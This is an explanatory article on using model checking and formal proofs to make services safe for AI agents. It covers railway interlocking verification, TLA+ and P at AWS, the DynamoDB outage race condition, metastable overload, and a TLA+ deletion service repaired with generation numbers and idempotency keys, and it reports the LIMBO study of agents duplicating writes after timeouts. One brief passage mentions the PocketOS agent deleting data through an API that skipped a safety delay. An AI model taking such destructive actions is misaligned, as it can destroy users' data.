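SafeCap, a British tool for verifying the software used in most computer-based interlockings on UK main lines, uses inductive invariants instead of listing states. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and preserved by every possible step. The proof for the deletion service had this form, with one invariant and a small proof for each of the three operations.

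*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to whole stations. One rule requires every section over a set of points to be clear whenever the interlocking commands those points to a new position. For each rule and each possible update of the interlocking's state, SafeCap tries to prove that the update preserves the rule. With about 50 rules and 10,000 updates, that makes 500,000 proofs. The interlocking may have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, but SafeCap doesn't have to check them one by one. The largest of three recent projects had 190 routes and 112,560 updates, and SafeCap's check took 265 seconds on a 16-core computer.

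The drawback is that a proof can fail even though the interlocking is safe. Suppose the parts of a route unlock one after another as a train passes through them. To save processing power, the interlocking may test only whether the last part is free and, if it is, treat the earlier ones as free too. Without information about the order of release, the prover must include a state where the last part is free and an earlier one is still locked. That state never occurs, but it makes the proof fail. The engineers then add the order of release as another invariant. Fewer than one in 10,000 provable cases fail in this way, which could mean up to about 50 false alarms among 500,000 proofs.

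Iliasov and colleagues used SafeCap on 26 UK mainline interlockings, six in trials and 20 in live commercial projects. Besides plain errors and false alarms, it reported violations that the designers had intended, such as allowing one train to couple to another. It also found vulnerabilities, which were safe only because of some other part of the data and could become dangerous after an apparently unrelated change. *SafeCap*, a page by SYSTRA, which developed the tool with Newcastle University, reports that the trials found previously unknown errors in data that were not in service, including some that would have let points move under trains.

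SafeCap had an advisory role at that time, alongside manual checks and tests. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was formally approved for use on the UK railway and used in many commercial projects. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team was still using it in live UK projects in 2025. The prover itself could also introduce errors. To address part of this problem, *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) uses the proof assistant Coq to formalise why the small proofs are the right ones to require.

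Ter Beek and colleagues report that the Paris transport operator RATP, the French national railway SNCF, Alstom and Siemens now routinely use model checking for interlockings. A project to verify new SNCF interlockings from Hitachi and Thales began in 2023 and was still running in 2026, and another covered a family of relay-based interlockings at RATP from 2024 to 2026. These examples don't show how many accidents the checks prevented. However, *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues, 2021) describes companies' adoption of formal methods as rather limited, although the European software standard highly recommends them for the most critical systems. For most of the 13 tools it assessed, including TLA+, the main obstacle was fitting them into existing development processes.

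### General rules and site data

Each of these methods separates general rules from data about a particular station. For example, the rule "points never move under a train" applies to all points at every station. *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers write the condition in general terms and a description of the track then turns it into conditions for a particular railway. Specialists can spend months on a general rule because hundreds of stations will use it, while the engineers at each station supply data in the notation they already know.

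The station's data still need their own check, because correct software is unsafe if its table is wrong. Some errors can be found without modelling train movements. For the two routes above, a simple rule would require that if one route's row lists the other as conflicting, the other's row does the same. This rule would catch the missing entry, but not a conflict omitted from both rows.

Railways check much of their data in this static way. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) tests trackside data for the European Train Control System against a set of rules, but does not test how trains behave. In a Siemens trial that ter Beek and colleagues describe, engineers planted three errors in a dataset and the checker found four, at least one of which they had not planted.

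The general rules vary because railways have different standards, and those standards change. Iliasov and colleagues therefore introduced named sets of rules, called dialects, in 2025 so that everyone can tell which rules a check covered. They warn that without a precise scope, a project may accidentally leave a requirement unverified.

### A row for the database service

The two-step version of Delete, with its separate Check and Remove, can have a row much like that of a route.

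| Part of the row | Route 1 | Delete |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Run from A to C | Erase the database |
| Conflicts with | Route 2 | Write |
| Set and locked | Points P in normal | Latest snapshot at the current version, protected from expiry |
| Clear | Sections B, P and C | No transaction still open |
| Released when | The train is in C and has left B and P | The erasure is complete, or the service has cancelled it |

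Write needs its own row that lists Delete as a conflict. The service then refuses a Write from the moment a Delete passes its test until the database is gone. Without that entry, the four-step loss that TLC found can happen again. Both that loss and the collision at P happen because the service accepts a second request after granting the first but before carrying it out.

A general rule for such services might be that no operation may destroy the only current copy of any data. The tables for databases, storage volumes and mailboxes would serve as the site data. The company would write and review the rule once, and a program would check every table against it.

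### Where the analogy stops

Train 1 can reach section B only by passing signal 1, because the track gives it no other route. A software caller may have another route to the data. The PocketOS agent, for example, used an API that lacked the dashboard's delay. The table is still correct in such a case, but it isn't applied to the caller's requests.

Iliasov and colleagues call it almost hopeless to prove the absence of all collisions in the strictest sense, since drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals. They instead verify signalling principles that keep the risk acceptable, including the requirement for free track beyond a red signal. The equivalent for a database is to assume that a bad deletion will occasionally get through and to keep the data recoverable, as the cloud platform Railway now does for 48 hours.

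Railway equipment also fails safely. When a track detector breaks, it shows the section as occupied, and trains stop. A service has to be designed to do the same, for example by treating a snapshot as out of date if it can't read the snapshot's status.

The layout of a station changes through planned projects, whereas a software company may change an interface every week. The check is fast enough to run that often. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, describes a prototype for the line between Shrewsbury and Crewe in which Siemens and the software company Prover generated and verified an interlocking in under 40 minutes, and rerunning the process after a change took only minutes. Preparation takes longer. SYSTRA puts the whole process at a couple of days per set of data, and Iliasov and colleagues note that most UK track plans exist only as PDF images or drawings that a program can't readily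 interpret. Software has an advantage here if its interface descriptions are already machine-readable.

New kinds of operation are a more serious problem. A rebuilt station still consists of track, points and signals, so the old rules apply to it. A new API call that transfers a database to another account is neither a write nor a deletion, and a rule about destroying copies does not cover it. The check would pass even though the original owner could lose the data. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the general rules cover each new call, which means every week at a company that adds calls weekly. Services for AI agents do not yet have anything comparable to the rules that signalling engineers can draw on, which have been refined through two centuries of operation and accidents.

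## What has model checking done for cloud providers, and what has it missed?

Cloud engineers have to write the properties as well as the model, because they have no signalling rulebook to check a design against. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began doing this in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes the results, and was published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2015.

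### Ten systems at Amazon

By 2014, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues give details for six components. Of the systems in the table, S3 stores files, DynamoDB is a database, and EBS provides disk volumes for virtual machines. The line counts exclude comments.

| System | Component | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | 2 errors, and more in proposed optimisations |
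| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | 1 error, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | 3 errors |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | 3 errors |
| Lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | More confidence, but a missed liveness error |
| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | 1 error, and a verified optimisation |

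The six specifications total 3,031 lines and revealed ten design errors, not counting those in proposed fixes and optimisations. The 102-line specification for EBS revealed as many errors as the 939-line one for DynamoDB.

Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication, had tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had run it under heavy load on real hardware. He had also written informal proofs, which uncovered several errors in early versions. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and ran TLC on ten machines with eight cores each. TLC found that data could be lost when a particular series of failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps, compared with four for the two-step deletion service. If only three steps were possible at each point, there would be 3³⁵ possible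 sequences, or about 50 million billion. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the error, and Rath was convinced that more of them would not have found it.

Bogdan Munteanu's work on S3 shows that a model checker can help even when the error is already known. Months of testing had revealed an error in an algorithm, and the team had designed and reviewed a fix. Munteanu specified the algorithm, and TLC found the error in seconds. It then found that the fixed version could still fail through a different sequence of steps, but a stronger fix passed.

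Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at every level got useful results after two to three weeks of learning TLA+, which many had taken up to solve a hard problem. In *TLA+ at AWS*, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) report finding more than 100 TLA+ models in Amazon's code. They write that an engineer usually hears about TLA+, learns it alone in under a week, repairs a protocol and moves on. They suggest that survival bias may explain the short learning times, since engineers who gave up left no models behind.

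Newcombe and colleagues said they did not know whether the code implemented the verified design. They also knew of no feasible way to predict a sustained slowdown, in which a server falls behind, clients time out and resend their requests, and the extra load keeps the server behind. The liveness error in the lock manager went undetected because nobody had used TLC to check liveness.

### From TLA+ to P

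*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. The paper attributes this to the language's abstract style, which is closer to mathematics than to the programs most developers write.

AWS has therefore developed the language P since 2019. In P, the deletion service would be a state machine that receives Write, Snapshot and Delete messages, and each agent would be another state machine that sends them. This approach is familiar to most Amazon developers, who already build systems out of services that exchange messages. It is hard to judge how much easier P is to learn, because Brooker and Desai give no learning times for it and Desai is one of its creators.

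In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a message to the TLA+ discussion group, Andrew had the impression that Amazon had largely moved from TLA+ to P. The move is not complete, since Amazon's engineers used both languages for the Aurora database and chose TLA+ when they investigated the DynamoDB outage.

The S3 team used P when it changed the service from eventual to strong consistency. Under eventual consistency, a read soon after a write may return the old data, whereas strong consistency guarantees the new data. The change affected the index S3 uses to look up stored objects, and the team found this change hard to get right at S3's scale. According to Brooker and Desai, the model helped the team remove several design errors early and gave it the confidence to make risky optimisations.

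A guard can also fail if it reads stale data. Suppose the deletion service keeps the database's version number in eventually consistent storage. The database is at version 8 and the snapshot is of version 7, but the guard of Delete reads an old copy of the version number, 7, and allows the deletion. Model checking the repaired TLA+ specification can't find this data loss because every guard in the specification reads the current values.

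For Aurora, engineers modelled the protocol that commits a transaction across several machines. The model helped them find a way to commit in 1.5 network round trips instead of two (three messages in a row instead of four) without giving up any safety property. Brooker and Desai describe such gains as typical, because cautious engineers can try bolder designs when they have a tool to check them.

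### A specification of what clients see

Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* collects reports from other providers that use the method, including Microsoft, MongoDB, Oracle and Google. Oracle's cloud division has written hundreds of specifications covering dozens of services. Most of these reports come from engineers who were pleased with the results, so they can't show how often the method found nothing.

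*Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) documents one case more fully. Cosmos DB is a distributed database on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The team specified only what clients can observe when they read and write, and left out the database's internal workings. The specification is 390 lines long and took two person-months.

The team used the specification to explain an outage in another Azure service. A server called FrontDoor wrote the data for a task to Cosmos DB and then sent a message to a server called Worker, which read the data and carried out the task. After a configuration change, FrontDoor wrote in one region and Worker read in another, so Worker sometimes failed to find the data. The fault was in production for 26 days before a customer found it, and it affected thousands of subscriptions over 28 days.

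The original review gave the added delay between regions as the cause. Hackett and colleagues found a more basic one. The database was set to session consistency, which guarantees that a client sees its earlier writes only if it presents a session token recording how far its session has progressed. FrontDoor and Worker did not share a token, so Worker had never been guaranteed to see FrontDoor's write, and the delay only exposed this fault. In TLC's counterexample, FrontDoor completes its write, but Worker reads from a copy of the database that hasn't received it. When the team changed the model so that FrontDoor passed its token to Worker, TLC no longer found the error. The original review's author agreed that this explanation made sense.

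The work also revealed an error in the documentation, which said that the database's consistent prefix setting prevented clients from seeing writes out of order. Suppose there are five copies of the database. Write A reaches copies 1, 2 and 3, and the later write B reaches copies 1, 4 and 5. Each write has reached a majority, so both succeed. A client that reads copy 5 and then copy 2 sees B followed by A. Microsoft has since rewritten the passage.

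A company that lets agents use another provider's database could write a similar specification without seeing the provider's code, but it would probably find the work harder. One member of the team was a Cosmos DB engineer who corrected drafts, whereas an outsider would have had to rely on the faulty documentation.

### How DynamoDB lost its addresses

DynamoDB was the first big success for TLA+ at Amazon. The race condition behind its October 2025 outage, outlined earlier, was in a different part of the service, which manages its entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses.

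In AWS's account, a component called the Planner regularly produces a plan for spreading traffic over DynamoDB's load balancers, which pass requests on to its servers. Components called Enactors apply the plan by changing DNS records. Three Enactors run in separate zones so that updates can continue if one fails. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a conference talk, available as an automatically generated transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each endpoint, a name customers connect to, has its own lock. An Enactor that can't get the lock waits and tries again. Before the outage, one Enactor failed several times in a row while the Planner kept producing new plans.

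The sequence below uses made-up plan numbers, as Howard did in the talk.

| Step | Event | Plan in force at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor 1 checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in force, then starts to apply it | 109 |
| 2 | Enactor 1 keeps failing to get a lock while newer plans take effect | 144 |
| 3 | Enactor 2 applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Enactor 2 starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 145 |
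| 5 | Enactor 1 gets the lock and applies plan 110 | 110 |
| 6 | Enactor 2's clean-up deletes plan 110 | None |

The lock did not prevent this because it covered only the update of a single endpoint, and Enactor 1 had compared the plans before it started working through the list of endpoints.

Accounts differ on how many Enactors took part in the race. Three were running, and the overview that precedes Kazuya's transcript describes a race between all three. AWS states that the race involved two, the delayed Enactor and the one that ran the clean-up. In Howard's illustration, the third Enactor is about to install plan 146, but the deletion does not depend on that step.

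The next plan should have restored the addresses. But each update also had to record the previously active plan, so that operators could return to it, and the system had to make both changes or neither. With no active plan to record, the code failed and no Enactor could install a new plan, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. The deletion happened at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and the records were complete again at 2:25 AM. The outage combined a safety failure, which removed the addresses, with a liveness failure, which kept the system from restoring them.

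Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the engineers had added every mechanism involved in the incident to make the system more reliable or easier to understand. These mechanisms included the redundant Enactors, the locks, the clean-up and the record for returning to an earlier plan.

### Models written after the outage

Andrew doubted that anybody outside Amazon had enough detail to reproduce the error. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, published a simplified model on October 30, ten days after the outage. The model is for the checker Spin and has one Planner and two Enactors. Each Enactor takes a plan, compares it with the current one, applies it and cleans up. One of the properties is:

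```
[] ( current_plan > 0 -> !plan_deleted[current_plan] )
```

In Spin's notation, `->` means "implies" and `!` means "not", so the property requires that the active plan is never a deleted one. Spin found a violation. The faster Enactor applies plan 4, and its clean-up deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3, relying on its earlier comparison. The faster Enactor continues its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Spin reported this sequence for a closely related property after storing only 23,201 states. Younas fixed the model by making the affected statements a single atomic step.

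muratbuffalo's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* followed with a TLA+ model, the first version of which ChatGPT had translated from the Spin model. That version treated all of an Enactor's work as one atomic action, so the race could not occur in it, and checking it before the outage would have found no error. The counterexample appeared only in a later version, which split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

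The two models show slightly different things. In the TLA+ version, as muratbuffalo describes it, an Enactor checks only whether its plan has been deleted, not whether the plan is newer than the current one. This model shows that a slow Enactor and a clean-up are enough to delete the active plan, but it doesn't explain why Amazon's comparison failed to prevent this. Younas's model explains the failure because it includes the outdated comparison. Neither model includes the record that blocked the repair. In Younas's model, the next plan an Enactor applies makes the addresses valid again, so Andrew's doubt was justified for that part of the outage.

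In its written summary, Amazon promises to fix the race and add protections, but only Howard's talk mentions formal modelling. The DynamoDB team had formal models of other components but none of this one, so it also had no model to use with PObserve, an AWS tool that compares a system's logs with a P specification. Howard notes that a unit test could run a million times without hitting the sequence. After the outage, the team wrote a TLA+ model with help from Amazon's AI assistant, Q, and used the model to validate the fix.

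The model showed that the original design was correct. Later changes had made the code differ from the design in small ways, and some of these differences caused the race. Howard concludes that a model written at the start would not necessarily have helped. Surfing Complexity goes further, saying it would not have caught the error because the error did not exist yet. This is true of a model that is checked only once. If engineers had updated the model and checked it again with every change, they might have caught the race. Rath's team caught an error in a planned data-migration feature for DynamoDB this way, using TLC. But this works only if engineers recognise that a small code change affects the design. Two years before the outage, Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche had listed the difficulty of preventing such drift as a weakness of TLA+.

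A model written after a failure can prove that the rules it describes allow the failure and that a proposed change prevents it. But it is weak evidence that modelling would have prevented the failure, because its author already knows which processes to include, where to split their steps and which property to check. Younas acknowledges this benefit of hindsight. Errors that a model reveals before anyone encounters them are better evidence. Lamport relays one such case from the search engine Elasticsearch, where David Turner's TLA+ model revealed an error that no user had reported. The developers fixed it in the next version. A user of the old version later reported a strange fault whose cause exactly matched the error the model had revealed.

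### Overload that outlasts its cause

The outage continued after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, Amazon's service for virtual machines, uses leases to keep track of its physical servers, and it needs DynamoDB to maintain the leases. Many expired while DynamoDB was down. According to AWS, EC2 then had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this state congestive collapse. At 4:14 AM, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the management machines. EC2 had all its leases back by 5:28 AM, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

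A metastable failure is one that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. Brooker and Desai rank such failures among the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a server can handle an average of 10 requests per second and clients send 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds resends its request, up to three times. In a simulation, the load rises to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returns to normal. By then, about 100 requests are waiting, so a new request waits about 10 seconds and its client times out before getting an answer. If every client resends three times, 9.5 requests per second become 38. The server spends most of its time on answers that nobody is waiting for, and the queue is still full 600 seconds after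 the load returned to normal. If the clients reduce their new requests to 8 per second, the system recovers quickly.

A safety property such as `Safe` holds throughout this failure, because the server does nothing forbidden. A liveness property such as "the queue eventually empties" may hold too, since random variation will at some point produce a long enough lull, whether that takes a minute or a month. A limit on response time is a safety property that would detect the problem, but Newcombe and colleagues considered such limits unrealistic because their disks, operating systems and networks do not guarantee response times. They also did not count brief slowdowns as errors.

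Engineers therefore need a model that includes rates and probabilities. Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly uses simulation, in some cases based on existing TLA+ and P models. Alvaro and colleagues instead define the system's state by the number of requests in it and the number waiting to be resent, then calculate how likely it is to move from one state to another. Their tool can show within milliseconds which settings make the queue likely to stay full, and takes at most a few hours to estimate recovery times. The estimates are reliable only after calibration with data from a more detailed simulation.

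Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only one form of the problem. They trace the problem to components that disrupt one another as each tries to stabilise itself. On one large gaming platform, this made the number of active servers repeatedly rise and fall. For overload caused by resent requests, they recommend handling original requests before repeated ones. They also show how to prove that a system will recover from a specified set of disturbances. Liveness properties are still useful for these proofs, but a guarantee of eventual recovery does not limit how long customers wait.

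The deletion service could fail in this way because a snapshot of a large database may take several minutes. If a thousand agents resend timed-out Snapshot calls, the service may use most of its capacity making copies that nobody is waiting for. No data would be lost, but deletions could be delayed for hours. Handling original requests first would help, if the service can identify which calls are repeats.

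## What do retries and lost replies break?

Agents repeat calls because replies sometimes fail to arrive. A repeated Snapshot only wastes capacity, but a repeated Delete can remove the wrong database. Suppose an agent sends Delete and gets no reply before its time limit. The network may have lost the request, so the database still exists. The service may have erased the database and the network lost the reply. Or the request may still be waiting and take effect later, which is called a late commit. The agent cannot tell from the missing reply which of these happened. Extra confirmation messages would not help, because the network can lose those too.

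Some networks and message queues also deliver a request twice when the caller sent it only once, which is called redelivery. The caller may see an ordinary success and have no reason to suspect a second copy.

Other parts of the system often resend requests too. In slides for a developer summit, Munjal describes five layers between a language model and a service, each retrying on its own and built on the assumption that another layer handles retries carefully. If each layer made up to three attempts, one decision by the agent could become 3⁵ = 243 requests.

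### A late Delete and a new database

The repaired deletion service performs the test and the erasure in one step. Suppose it holds a database named `orders` at version 7 and a snapshot of that version.

| Step | Event | Database under the name `orders` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent sends Delete, and the network delays it | The old one |
| 2 | The agent times out and sends Delete again | The old one |
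| 3 | The second copy arrives, and the service erases the database | None |
| 4 | Another agent creates a new database with the same name | The new one |
| 5 | That agent takes a snapshot | The new one |
| 6 | The first copy arrives, and the service erases the database | None |

The guard of Delete is true at step 6 because the snapshot of the new database is current. The invariant `Safe` also holds afterwards because the latest snapshot contains the deleted database's final version. The data can be restored, but the service has deleted a database that nobody asked it to delete. The specification therefore also needs the property that a request deletes no database other than the one it was meant for.

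### Delayed and duplicated messages in TLA+

The earlier model cannot express this property because it does not represent a call separately from its effect. The extended model adds three variables. `gen` is the generation number, which is 1 for the first database under the name and 2 for the next. `msgs` is the set of Delete requests that agents have sent, each represented by the generation it was meant for. `wrong` becomes true if a request removes a generation other than the one it was meant for. Initially, `gen` is 1, `msgs` is the empty set and `wrong` is false. Write and Snapshot stay as they were, except that they also leave the new variables unchanged.

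```
Send == /\ msgs' = msgs \union {gen}
        /\ UNCHANGED <<gen, ver, snap, gone, wrong>>

Delete == \E m \in msgs :
            /\ ~gone
            /\ snap = ver
            /\ gone' = TRUE
            /\ wrong' = (m # gen)
            /\ UNCHANGED <<gen, ver, snap, msgs>>

Create == /\ gone
          /\ gen = 1
          /\ gen' = 2
          /\ ver' = 0
          /\ snap' = none
          /\ gone' = FALSE
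          /\ UNCHANGED <<msgs, wrong>>

Next == Write \/ Snapshot \/ Send \/ Delete \/ Create

Meant == ~wrong
```

The expression `\E m \in msgs` means "for some message m in msgs", and `#` means "is not equal to". Send has no guard, because an agent may send a request at any time.

Delete leaves the message in the set `msgs`, so the same message can arrive again, whether because the agent resent it or because the network duplicated it. The model also includes every delay and loss, because nothing forces a message to arrive soon or at all. The service does not store `wrong`, which is in the model only for TLC to check.

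With `Meant` as an invariant, TLC finds a six-step counterexample: Snapshot, Send, Delete, Create, Snapshot, Delete. The counterexample has one Send where the table has two, because one message in the set represents all its copies. `Safe` holds in every state of the counterexample.

### Generation numbers

One extra line in the guard of Delete repairs the design:

```
            /\ m = gen
```

The service now gives each database a generation number that it never reuses, and a Delete request must include the number of the database it is meant to delete. In the table, the delayed copy carries the old generation number, so the service rejects it at step 6.

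TLC finds 24 states and no violation in the repaired model. While the first database exists, the model has the same five pairs of version and snapshot as before, each with or without a Delete request sent, which makes ten states. Two more states follow the database's deletion. The second database adds another twelve in the same way.

The result doesn't depend on the limit of two generations. Each request names one generation, Delete takes effect only on that generation, and no generation can be deleted twice. A request can therefore remove only the database it names, no matter how many agents there are or how late copies of the request arrive. Fencing tokens use the same kind of comparison to protect locks.

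The number stops old requests, but an agent that chooses the wrong database and names its current generation can still delete it.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. An idempotency key makes other operations behave this way. The key is an identifier that the caller creates for each request and sends with every copy of it. The service carries out the first copy, records the key with the reply, and answers later copies with the recorded reply.

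In the model, each message becomes a record with two fields, `key` and `meant`, and the service keeps a set `used` of the keys it has carried out. The line `m = gen` gives way to two others:

```
            /\ m.key \notin used
            /\ used' = used \union {m.key}
```

The service has to check the key, erase the database and record the key in one step. If it erased the database first and crashed before recording the key, it would treat a second copy of the request as new.

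This fixes the sequence in the table because both copies carry the same key, but it does not guarantee `Meant` in general. With two keys, TLC can find a seven-step counterexample: Snapshot, Send with key *a*, Send with key *b*, Delete by *b*, Create, Snapshot, Delete by *a*. The service has never carried out a request with key *a*, so it deletes the new database. This can happen when two agents request the same deletion, or when one agent changes its key before resending.

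A delete request needs a generation number, which fixes the object it can affect. Once that object is gone, a second copy of the request is harmless. Sending an email or charging a card has no such target, so these requests need an idempotency key, which limits how many times a request takes effect.

An agent's retry is also likely to carry a different key if the software derives the key from the request. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that conventional client code resends an identical request, whereas an agent reads the timeout error and generates a new call. The new call may reword an argument or add a field, which changes any key computed as a hash of the request. The software around the language model should create one key for each intended action and attach it to every attempt.

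The designer must also decide whether the service records the key of a refused call. Suppose the service refuses a Delete because the snapshot is stale, and the agent decides to keep the database and takes a fresh snapshot as a backup. If the service did not record the refused key, a delayed copy of the Delete would now pass the guard and delete the database. If the service did record it, every copy gets the refusal, and the agent must use a new key to request the deletion again. Recording the key is safer for dangerous operations.

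### How long must a service remember a key?

A service cannot keep every key for ever without its storage growing with every call. Forgetting a key has a simple effect in the model:

```
Forget == /\ used' = {}
          /\ UNCHANGED <<gen, ver, snap, gone, msgs, wrong>>
```

With this action in `Next`, the loss can occur again with a single key. The trace is the original six steps plus a Forget between the two deletions.

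The server software of AdCP, an advertising protocol for agents, includes such a store. For each caller and key, it keeps the reply, an expiry time, and a hash of the request. If a caller reuses a key with a different request, the service reports a conflict. After the expiry time, a look-up finds nothing, so the service can't distinguish an expired key from a new one.

The service therefore has to keep a key for longer than any copy can be delayed. This is hard to guarantee with agents, because an agent that resumes an interrupted task the next day may resend a call from its saved history. A safer design puts a deadline in each request. The service keeps the key until the deadline and can then safely delete it, because it refuses any copy that arrives later. This works only if the clocks on all the service's machines agree closely enough.

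Generation numbers take less storage, because the service needs only one counter for each name or one for the whole service. But the service must keep the counter after deleting the database. If it deletes both and the next database starts at 1 again, the old Delete request matches the new database.

### Two propositions about timeouts

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that, in one case, an agent cannot make up for a service's lack of keys by checking what happened to a request before resending it.

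Li's first proposition concerns a write that has no key and is not idempotent, such as sending an email. The write times out at time *t*₀. In one world, the service never carries it out. In the other, the service carries it out after a further delay δ. A read may lag behind the truth by a time λ. The agent follows some policy that depends only on what it observes, and in the first world that policy always completes the task within a time *T*. The proof has four steps:

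1. In the first world, the email goes out only if the agent sends the request again. The policy must therefore resend by *t*₀ + *T*.
2. In the second world, the original has no visible effect before *t*₀ + δ + λ. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds up to the moment when it resends.
3. The policy depends only on observations, so the agent also resends in the second world.
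4. The original then takes effect as well, and the recipient gets two emails.

The argument requires only that δ + λ exceed *T*, a weaker condition than Li states. An agent can therefore create a duplicate even after the original has taken effect, if the read doesn't show the effect yet.

The agent has two options. It can give up the guarantee of completing the task, for example by asking a person. Or, if it knows that no request stays in flight for longer than Δ, it can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few services publish such a bound.

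The second proposition is that keys are enough to make each request take effect exactly once, if the agent resends with the same key until it gets an answer. This requires that the service carry out the request for each key at most once, return the original result to later copies, resume an interrupted batch where it stopped, and keep the key long enough. An answer must also eventually get through. The request takes effect at most once because every copy, including one still in flight, carries the same key, and at least once because the agent stops only after an answer.

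### The LIMBO experiments

Li built a test environment called LIMBO to measure how often agents create duplicates. It simulates six services, for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database rows and software deployment. Its 12 kinds of task include billing several customers and announcing a release. A program records every effect and counts the duplicates, so no language model is needed as a judge. A duplicate counts even if the agent later undoes it.

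LIMBO introduces 12 kinds of fault:

| What the agent sees | What the service does |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing |
| Timeout | Carries out the write, but the reply is lost |
| Timeout | Carries out the write 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Timeout | Carries out the write between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the agent sent it |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | Nothing |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | Carries out the write |
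| Timeout on a batch | Carries out the first half |
| Success | Carries out the write twice |
| Temporarily unavailable | Nothing |
| Too many requests | Nothing |
| Lasting outage | Nothing |
| Error about a renamed field | Nothing |

The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models from five providers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An episode is one attempt at a task. In the main experiment, every model faced the same faults at the same points, and each task ended with an instruction to do every action exactly once. These are the shares of episodes with a duplicate:

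| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply after a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Server error although the write took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit after 90 seconds | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% each |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, is not in these groups because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

Frontier models handle a lost reply well because they check before resending, but this habit fails under late commits, where the original request takes effect after the timeout. Across the eight models, agents resent within a minute of the timeout in 297 late-commit episodes, and 69% of those produced a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending also produced one. Almost all of these 123 were using reads with a known lag, and they counted that lag from the timeout. For example, if a request takes effect 90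 seconds after it is sent and reads lag by 120 seconds, the result becomes visible 210 seconds after sending. An agent that times out before the 90 seconds are up and then waits 120 seconds still checks too early. Of the 84 agents that never resent, only 1% had a duplicate.

The choice of model makes no difference when a request is redelivered. The agent sees a success, so only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate, and most of LIMBO's write operations don't accept one.

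Li injected a fault into nearly every episode, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use. They also depend on the mix of services. Of the 11 ways to make a non-idempotent write, only two accept a key, which Li considers generous compared with many real interfaces. The individual figures are uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate under late commits, 25%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 42%.

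When Li removed the instruction to do everything exactly once, duplicates under late commits rose from 58% to 71% among six of the models. For faults that a check could resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%, mostly in the weaker models.

### What reduced the duplicates

In another experiment with four models, Li made the services accept a key with every write and documented this in the tool descriptions. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% under late commits and from 74% to 7% under redelivery. The agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, although nobody had told them to.

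The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the retry used a new one. In 432 late-commit cases, the agent resent the write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. When software outside the model attached the keys, the rate of exactly-once success (the agent completed the task and nothing happened more often than it should) reached 99%.

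Waiting worked well only for short and predictable delays. When every late request took 90 seconds, a program that waited 120 seconds before checking had a 99% exactly-once success rate and took an average of 3.8 simulated minutes per episode. When delays varied up to two hours, waiting an hour had only an 84% success rate and took almost 50 minutes per episode. Keys attached by software had a 94% success rate and took 1.5 minutes.

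Automatic retries below the agent cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. A wrapper that imitated common client libraries resent requests up to three times after a timeout or server error, which turned every lost reply into a duplicate before any result reached the model. The choice of agent software otherwise made little difference. Three commercial command-line agents and a minimal program had duplicate rates between 26% and 30% on the same faults.

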